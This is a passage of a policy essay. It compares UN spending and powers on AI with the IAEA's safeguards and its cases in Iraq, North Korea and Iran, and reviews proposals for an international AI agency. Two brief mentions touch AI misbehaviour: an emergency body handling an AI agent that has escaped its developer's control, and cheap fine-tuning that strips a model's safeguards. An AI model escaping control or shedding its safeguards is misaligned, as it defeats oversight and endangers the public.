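| Amazon | 220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to 205 billion |
| Microsoft | about 170 billion |
| Meta | up to 145 billion |
| UN regular budget, all subjects | 3.45 billion |
| UN technology office, as proposed in 2024 | 3.4 million |

Together the four companies could spend as much as $740 billion. At that rate they would spend the technology office's proposed yearly budget about every two and a half minutes, and the UN's entire regular budget in less than two days. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts their total at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

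The plan gave the UN office 16 posts, ten of them new. Salaries and other staff costs would have taken about $3.1 million in 2026, leaving less than $300,000 for everything else. The office's predecessor had 11 positions, two of them vacant. It received about $5.3 million in donations between January 2021 and November 2024, more than 60 per cent of it from the European Union and one American foundation.

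The office may have received less than planned. The United Nations at first sought more money for it in the 2026 budget, but deep cuts across the organisation followed. According to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, the budget the General Assembly approved largely follows a proposal to cut funds by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent.

It's easy to read too much into this comparison. A city's food inspectors cost far less than its restaurants, but that doesn't mean the city neglects food safety. Most of the companies' money buys buildings and machines, which a regulator doesn't need, and the machines also run ordinary services for customers. The UN figure also leaves out a lot: a 2021 UN survey drew more than 500 submissions on digital work from across the system, other UN agencies help run the Dialogue, and national governments pay for their own experts.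 On the other hand, the office deals with every kind of digital technology, so AI gets only part of its small budget.

A fairer test is whether a body has enough money for its job. The UN office's sixteen staff can prepare meetings and coordinate between agencies. They could not inspect data centres on several continents or test new frontier models from several companies, which takes specialised engineers and a lot of compute. The IAEA, which does send inspectors, has a budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars. By that standard, international oversight of frontier AI has almost no resources. But the UN office is small largely because governments never asked it to inspect anything, and a bigger budget would not by itself give its staff access to companies.

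### Authority

Suppose a company is about to release a model that outside researchers suspect could help someone make a biological weapon. Could any international body order a test, send inspectors to the company or stop the release?

The UN Scientific Panel's terms call for one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and draw on existing research. The terms do not oblige companies to show the Panel unreleased models, so its members depend largely on what companies and researchers choose to publish. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum that produces summaries by its co-chairs and contributions to other UN talks. Neither body deals with military AI. The technology office would not take on oversight, since the UN told its budget committee that the office's role was "horizontal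 facilitation and not hierarchical oversight".

The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe have no such powers either. In principle, the UN Security Council could order states to act if it decided that a model threatened international peace. But the United States and China, whose companies such an order would mostly concern, can each veto it.

The European Commission is the main exception. It can evaluate models, fine developers, and tell a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Twenty-seven countries have in effect handed these powers to a common authority, which shows that states will sometimes do so. But they had already spent decades building shared courts and a shared market, and the Commission cannot stop a release in California or Shenzhen.

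The best evidence against the claim of neglect is the diplomacy of the second half of 2026. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July with thousands of participants, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The Scientific Panel published a preliminary report there stressing the urgent need for guardrails. At the meeting, Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a network for building AI skills, a Global Fund for AI and a project on AI's environmental effects. In September, more than twenty countries declared their support for mandatory testing, and the Security Council and national leaders also took up AI governance. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the UN a leading force in AI governance. Hickok and Rotenberg's group has a stake in that view, because their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital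 Policy, had proposed an international panel on AI to the UN.

After those months, it is hard to argue that governments are ignoring AI. The Global Fund may also bring in some money. But authority over AI barely changed. None of Guterres's initiatives lets the UN test a model or delay its release, and the countries that called for mandatory testing can require it only under their own laws.

Supporters of the UN process can reply that governments often grant authority last, since they may need to agree on the facts and get used to meeting first, and that voluntary texts can gain weight over time. The OECD's principles were only recommendations in 2019, but by 2024 many national strategies referred to them. This is a good reason not to dismiss the Panel and the Dialogue, though the principles spread so easily partly because governments could endorse them without admitting inspectors. The future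 of the two UN bodies is also unsettled, since the General Assembly may decide whether they continue when it reviews its wider digital agreement in the session that begins in September 2027.

"Neglect" is also an odd word here, because the American government knows about the idea of an international authority over AI and Kratsios rejected it in front of the Security Council. A day earlier, the United States had told the General Assembly that it would pioneer an AI system for verifying compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons. Washington was willing to support international verification for weapons that almost every state has already given up, but it has not accepted the same for its own AI companies. More attention to the question will not change that unless the terms on offer also change.

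## How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

People who want a global body for AI often cite the IAEA as the precedent, because governments have let its inspectors into sensitive plants. The inspectors check uranium and plutonium in countries that do not trust one another. The first plan for international control of atomic energy went much further than inspection, and it failed.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

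In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, published a plan to put dangerous atomic work under international control. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, contributed many of its ideas. The group doubted that inspectors could enforce a simple ban. Producing reactor fuel involves most of the steps needed to make a bomb, so inspectors in nationally owned plants would have to guess at a government's intentions. The group wanted an international authority to control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. If a government then seized a plant, other countries would know that it intended to build a bomb.

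Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had picked as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted governments to destroy their weapons first and work out controls afterwards. Either order required one side to take the risk of acting first and trust the other to follow. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority.

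Backovsky and Bryson recount in *Going Nuclear?* that a Soviet veto ended the plan. In their history of the episode, which Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect some of the nuclear powers' uranium and make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency's Statute came into force in July 1957. Governments never handed over much uranium, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers, but the Statute also allowed the agency to carry out inspections.

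At first, the agency's safeguards, its system of declarations, accounting and inspections, applied only to the reactors and materials that a state had agreed to submit, often because a supplier had made this a condition of sale. A government could admit inspectors to one reactor and build another nearby that they had no right to see. The first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors.

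The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, widened the agency's job. By then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty let those five keep theirs. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In exchange, these states kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from countries that already had it, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

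Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping more countries from getting the bomb. Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the regime took decades to establish, and the agency gained some of its most useful powers only in the 1990s.

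### How safeguards work

A state that joins the treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It then sends the agency a list of its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles the material. Inspectors compare each design with the building, ideally before the plant starts up, so that they know every route by which material could enter or leave.

The operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the state reports the totals to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships out 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If inspectors measure 119 kg, the missing kilogram may be stuck in the pipes, a scale may be off, or somebody may have taken it. Specialists call the difference "material unaccounted for" and use statistics to judge whether ordinary measurement error could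 explain it.

In very large plants, the accounts are not enough to show whether plutonium has been diverted. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for several bombs, without anyone cheating.

Inspectors visit nuclear sites, where they count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, cameras keep recording, and seals show whether someone has opened a container or moved it. Inspectors also wipe walls and equipment with cotton swabs, because work with uranium or plutonium leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up. A laboratory can tell from a few of these particles whether anyone enriched uranium in the building, and sometimes to what level.

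Each year the agency uses this information to draw a conclusion about each state. If a state has not explained a discrepancy, the agency's Director General takes the matter to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. If the Board votes to find the state in non-compliance, the Statute requires it to report the finding to all the agency's members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Security Council can order sanctions or freeze assets. The agency's own penalties are milder. It can stop giving the state technical help and suspend the state's membership rights.

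### Why the threshold is in kilograms

The agency tries to detect the loss of what it calls a significant quantity of nuclear material, rather than of every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The agency also sets a goal for how quickly it should notice if that much goes missing.

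| Material | Significant quantity | Time to detect a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | one month |
| Uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium | 75 kg | one year |

Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The agency counts uranium as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. The time limits are shorter for material that a state could turn into a weapon quickly.

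In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, which is why news reports say that Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. These thresholds are conventions, and some weapons experts think they are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the agency's threshold of 8 kg.

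Even an imperfect threshold makes inspection practical. Nobody can copy plutonium or send it over a network, it gives off radiation that instruments can detect, and a country needs specialised plants to produce it. Inspectors can therefore check that no 8 kg or 25 kg lot has disappeared without judging whether a government is peaceful, and a Russian and an American inspector should reach the same answer from the same measurements. The threshold also helps the agency decide where to spend its time. A country with a few laboratory samples needs hardly any visits, while an enrichment plant needs them constantly. AI has no obvious equivalent material to measure, though some proposals would count chips instead.

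### Money, staff and members

The agency had 180 member states in mid-2025, and it employs about 2,500 people, a few hundred of them inspectors. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Verification accounts for €171.4 million of that, or 39 per cent of the operating budget. In 2024 inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The 2026 verification budget works out to roughly €130,000 for each of those locations.

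Much of the rest pays for help with nuclear power, reactor safety, cancer treatment and farming. The agency also expects about €129 million for technical cooperation in 2026, most of it from a separate fund. Many members have no reactors and no interest in bombs, and this help gives them a reason to belong.

The agency depends on the states it inspects for its money. Governments froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 figure, which left the agency with €51 million less over two years than originally proposed, although the amount of material and the number of plants under safeguards keep growing. Some members also pay late or not at all. Unpaid contributions had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. In June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half its members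 had not paid for the year. These included some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They found the material Iraq had declared where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment for a bomb, partly in other buildings of the same complex. The agency learned the extent of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq.

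Inspectors had done their job competently, but its scope was too narrow. They checked whether a state's declaration was correct but had little means of checking whether it was complete.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on uranium mines, on fuel research that involves no nuclear material, and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask for access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs there. The agency also makes more use of satellite images, trade records and intelligence from governments.

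No state has to accept the Protocol. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, by the IAEA's count. The agency's yearly conclusions differ between states with and without the Protocol. The table groups the conclusions for 2024, as listed by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

| What the IAEA concluded for 2024 | States |
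|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 92 |
| No sign of diversion of the items covered by a limited or voluntary agreement | 8 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

Only the conclusion in the first row covers undeclared material, the problem found in Iraq, and every state in that row has an Additional Protocol. Another 61 states have a protocol, but the agency was still assessing whether they had undeclared material, which can take years. The 15 states without a conclusion hold little or no nuclear material and still use an old form of agreement that exempts them from most checks.

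In 2003 the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors were right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. Backovsky and Bryson take ElBaradei's report as proof that the secretariat is independent of the agency's most powerful member, and they think this independence, together with technical skill, explains why governments trust the agency.

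### North Korea and the limits of being caught

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times and might therefore have more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea kept the waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council.

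Up to that point the system had worked almost as its designers intended. The Security Council then asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, which the agency's inspectors had not found. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The Council did not impose sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

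In the terms of the two-state example, Iraq before 1991 was a failure of p, the chance of catching a cheat. North Korea was mainly a failure of F, the penalty. Inspectors caught it cheating more than a decade before its first nuclear test, so better cameras would not have helped, but the countries that could have punished it severely enough did not agree to do so. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and the United States and South Korea feared a war that could have destroyed Seoul.

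### Iran

Iran's case involves both problems. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before the agency knew about it. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the sanctions that followed helped bring about a 2015 agreement in which Iran limited its enrichment and gave inspectors more access. The United States left that agreement in 2018. Iran then enriched well beyond the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

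Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. After years of unsatisfactory answers from Iran, the Board found it in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day and the United States soon joined in, as Murphy reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants.

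Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites since. By November 2025 they were again visiting many of the undamaged ones, according to the IAEA (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. Iran gave inspectors no access to any of its declared facilities from June until early September, according to a joint Western statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). On 12 September they began a four-day visit to the Bushehr power station. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in November that Bushehr was the only site inspectors had seen in the last quarter, as Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports. Bushehr is one of the least worrying sites they could have visited, because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent.

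The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but by then it had not verified Iran's for 17 months. It believes more than 200 kg is at one site, but it does not know how much survived. It also does not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about that plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

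Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Trump was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep its findings confidential. Western governments reply that inspectors are ready to return and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations. Iran's argument is hard to assess from outside, because the threat of more air strikes gives it a reason to hide whatever it has left, but it could offer the same explanation if it wanted to build a bomb.

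The strikes were fairly close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose as the last resort against a rival's AI project. The strikes wrecked the plants, but afterward the attackers knew less about the uranium than they had known through the agency the week before.

Enforcement through the agency was slow. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, but the Board repeatedly postponed this to give Iran time to change course, as the four Western sponsors acknowledged in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. Twenty-three states voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Another could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security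 Council* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

Older UN sanctions had returned a year earlier, by a route that a veto could not block. When the Council lifted them under the 2015 agreement, it provided that they would return 30 days after any party complained, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that only four of the Council's 15 members voted in September to keep the sanctions off. Even with the nine votes it needed, the resolution would have failed if Britain, France or the United States had vetoed it. For once the veto favoured enforcement, and other agreements could copy this clever provision. However, Russia and China dispute that the sanctions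 are valid, and Iran has kept the bombed sites closed.

### What the agency does not do

The agency inspects enrichment plants and reactors that governments and companies own and run. Acheson and Lilienthal's group thought in 1946 that this arrangement would fail, and wanted an international authority to own the technology. The agency owns very little nuclear material apart from a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a country that loses its normal supply.

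National regulators, not the agency, decide who may build and operate a reactor, and they can shut one down. The agency publishes safety standards and sends teams of experts to governments that invite them, but it cannot close a dangerous plant.

The agency also does not disarm the nuclear powers. The five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have voluntary agreements with the agency, which applied safeguards at a total of ten selected facilities across the five countries in 2024. These agreements let them withdraw material from safeguards at will, which no other member of the treaty can do. The treaty sets no deadline for their promise to negotiate disarmament and assigns no inspectors to check it. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, the world still has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. For most of that time, states without nuclear weapons have complained that only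 their obligations under the treaty come with inspections.

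## Proposals for a similar agency for AI

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?* He modelled it on the IAEA and the bargain behind it. Countries would get help using AI for peaceful purposes and in return would accept limits on the most dangerous kinds, such as systems that nobody could control or contain. Chesterman also raised two difficulties that Hatz finds throughout the later literature. Software is harder to track than uranium, and no event has alarmed governments about AI the way Hiroshima alarmed them about nuclear weapons.

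The idea became widely known in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in a blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence projects. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted the authority to ignore smaller projects and let each country decide what an AI may say. In June, Guterres said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. Belfield lists academics, companies, governments and the Pope among the supporters that year, but he concedes that none had offered a substantive design.

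Both Altman and Guterres have since asked for something looser. A UN advisory body that Guterres set up in October 2023 considered an agency but decided in its final report a year later not to recommend one yet. On 24 November 2026, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of evaluating its risks and a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He mentioned nuclear energy only alongside aviation and medicine, as fields that earned public trust because their makers were held accountable for what they built. Altman called for a "simple framework" in July 2026. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, describe it as a forum led by the United States and point out that he did not mention the UN.

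### Where an inspectorate fits

Inspection is only one of the jobs an international body could do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips, and groups them into four possible bodies.

| Body | Main job | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific view of the benefits and risks | The UN's climate science panel |
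| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA, and the bodies for civil aviation and money laundering |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI or spread access to it | The vaccine alliance Gavi, and the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the compute and model access they need for safety work | CERN, the European physics laboratory |

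The UN Scientific Panel now does roughly the first of these jobs. The IAEA appears in two rows because it both inspects nuclear facilities and shares technology, so someone who asks for "an IAEA for AI" may be thinking mainly of the help it gives to poorer countries.

Ho and colleagues also ask which jobs each goal requires. If governments only want to harmonise their regulations, so that a company does not face a dozen different sets of tests, they need common standards and help in applying them, but nobody has to monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues mark monitoring as a "maybe" for making AI safe and as a "yes" only for managing rivalry between states. This is a problem for anyone designing an inspectorate, because the rivals who most need monitoring are also the least likely to allow it. They think monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, although they add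 that the great powers might share an interest in safety.

*International AI Institutions*, a wider review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos later in 2023, sorted the proposals into seven models: bodies that build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate national policies, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or distribute AI's benefits. An inspectorate would be an enforcement body. An emergency body has no clear counterpart among the four in the table, but it might be easier to agree on. For example, it could warn governments about an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control and help them contain it, without any right to enter a data centre beforehand.

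### What each agency could do

Belfield proposes four institutions that build on one another, starting with national law. A company planning a training run above about 10^26 FLOP would have to notify its government. Later, the company might also have to submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power station does, and wait for approval. An international agency would then write common standards for these national systems, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and help to share the benefits of frontier AI. Its first checks could be simple, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and visits to data centres would come last.

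The agency would get its leverage from Belfield's third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many of the steps in making such chips can each be performed by only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. His fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models in highly secure facilities and eventually seek agreements with their adversaries.

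A ban on chip imports would put pressure on a country such as Brazil, but little on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China has faced American chip controls since 2022, so the offer of certified access would be closer to a reward. Smuggling would also weaken the ban. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

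In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone whose chips had more total computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods could let a developer do more with less compute. The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

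Chesterman's own plans have become more modest. He and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who also worked on the UN advisory body's reports, want an agency that maintains a shared evidence base and supports common standards for testing and incident reporting. It would also help governments learn to regulate AI and give them a trusted place to exchange information about risks. They say it would not "license every model". It might still license a few, but none of the tasks they list involves licensing.

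| | OpenAI's founders (2023) | Belfield | MIRI draft | Chesterman and Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers its authority? | High capability or large use of compute | Training above about 10^26 FLOP, a figure that would rise | Training above 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100-class chips | Nothing specific |
| What may it inspect? | AI systems and the results of audits | Company documents, then chip use and data centres | Chips, training runs and research | What governments and companies agree to share |
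| What may it forbid? | Some deployments | Little directly, since national regulators would decide | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Nothing |
| Who controls it? | An unspecified international authority | Member states, starting with allies | A coalition led by the United States and China | Willing states at first, with scientists, companies and civil society involved |
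| What follows a breach? | Unspecified | Loss of access to advanced chips | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | No penalty |

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft would forbid it because it is 300 times the limit. The draft would also have forbidden GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, since Belfield puts its training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In Belfield's system, the company's government would assess the run and could refuse it, and the international agency would check that the government did this properly. The authority that OpenAI's founders described could let the company train the model and then restrict its release. Chesterman and Hall's agency could help the national regulator design a good test but could not step in if the regulator did nothing.

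Chesterman and Hall argue that voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority", but the agency they describe would have very little authority of its own and would depend on national governments to use theirs. That may be a sensible way to start, though it would give the agency far less authority than most people imagine when they hear a comparison with nuclear inspectors.

The designs also differ in their timetables. In 2025 Robinson proposed creating an agency by 2028, while Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades. He hoped that one of them would grow out of regular AI summits and the network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. That network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chesterman and Hall still want to build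 on its work and place it under a global institution.

### A candidate for Secretary-General

The nuclear comparison has also come up in the contest to succeed Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. On 16 September one candidate, the Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat Ivonne A-Baki, urged governments to regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons, as reported in AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A-Baki, whom Tonga nominated, said the world was close to a third world war in which AI would be a threat alongside nuclear weapons, according to a Lithuanian version of the story, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She wanted the United States and China to agree on the technology's future and described herself as a very good friend of Trump.

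She did not describe an agency, inspectors or any limit on what companies may build. Her comparison, taken literally, would be bad for most countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets only five of its members have nuclear weapons.

A-Baki has not done well since. A candidate needs nine votes and no opposition from any of the five permanent members to win the Security Council's recommendation. A-Baki was among the bottom two of seven candidates in a straw poll on 16 October, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). She was still in the race in early November, when there were eight candidates, as Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026) reports. Later that month, every candidate reportedly faced opposition from at least two permanent members, according to Arete News' *U.N. leadership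 race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026).

Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the Security Council's tenth straw poll for secretary-general on 30 November with 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). AP's *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Council had still not chosen anyone by 4 December. Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, is also a candidate, and two permanent members opposed him in October. If an AI agency relied on the Security Council to punish violations, any of the same five permanent members could veto the punishment.

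### What nuclear history can teach

Hatz's review of the nuclear comparison is the most systematic. It covers 43 works in English, which she found by searching academic databases and the web. They deal with the years around the first atomic bombs, military strategy, international institutions and treaties, or safety regulation inside a single country. Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without studying a nuclear case closely or that make no recommendations for AI, so her selection probably favours people who find the comparison useful. Even so, most of the works that analyse an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations, and many scholars consider it a mistake to copy any single institution.

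Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that much of its value does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, such as deterrence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted for AI. It also provides warnings. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got past the American bomb project's security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that a secret lead will give them time for it, because rivals would learn the key ideas and stay close behind.

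Her other argument is that nuclear history makes bold proposals easier to discuss. American officials took international control of atomic plants seriously in 1946, so similar ideas for AI are less outlandish than they may sound. This is a fair reason to discuss such ideas, but little evidence of whether they would work. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from, so nobody can tell which parts of it were luck. Hatz adds that AI may change so quickly that a different period of nuclear history becomes relevant before researchers have finished studying the previous one.

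### The objections

Critics of an agency often point out that AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can fill in a tax return, help design a drug or look for weaknesses in a power grid. The IAEA can check that a country's uranium has stayed in peaceful use, but nobody could give a similar assurance about a model that millions of people use for different things. This rules out a close copy of the IAEA's safeguards. An agency could still focus on a few very large training runs, or on a few dangers such as help with biological weapons.

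The agency would need a way to decide which models to examine. Belfield uses a compute threshold because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. But the amount of compute that indicates danger keeps changing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for $10 million in four years, and many more developers could afford to build one. Belfield also thinks the largest runs could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which is 2,000 times his threshold. Raising the threshold to keep up with the largest runs would exclude models that the agency had recently considered dangerous, while leaving it unchanged would give the agency more developers to watch every year.

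Gomes points out that no compute threshold can stop people from removing a model's safeguards. Researchers have done this by training a model further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Someone could do the same to a downloaded model with far less compute than the thresholds in the table. Gomes still wants an international body similar in function to the IAEA, but one that relies partly on security features built into chips, so that people could keep using downloadable models under some supervision. He worries that simply restricting access would push users in poorer countries towards unsupervised tools and make them more dependent on foreign providers.

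Critics also say that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield replies that training is a physical process, even if the trained model is intangible. He estimates that the largest run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. This is a good answer for training, provided that inspectors can tell what the chips are doing, but not for a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, a situation with no real parallel in the nuclear world. Belfield also accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if developers could build frontier models with far less compute or spread the work across many small sites.

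An AI agency could inspect private companies if governments had enough legal control over their own developers. The IAEA already inspects plants that companies own, because the government that signed the agreement has to make sure that inspectors can get in. The United States would first have to pass stronger laws, since it relies mostly on voluntary promises from companies. The agency's job would be easier because, by Belfield's count, it would only need to deal with the five to ten largest companies. Chesterman and Hall argue that the main conflict is between governments and companies, rather than between East and West. That may underestimate the rivalry between countries, since American officials cite competition with China as a reason to leave their companies alone.

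Disagreement about the danger is a harder problem. Critics argue that governments agreed on the nuclear threat when they created the IAEA in 1957, and that no such agreement exists for AI. Belfield answered in 2024 that the leading states already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would settle more of the question. Testing can narrow disputes about what a model can do, but Kratsios dismissed existential risk altogether in 2025, so evidence alone may not get governments to agree. Nuclear history gives another reason for doubt, since the United States and the Soviet Union knew in 1946 what an atomic bomb could do and still could not agree on how to control it.

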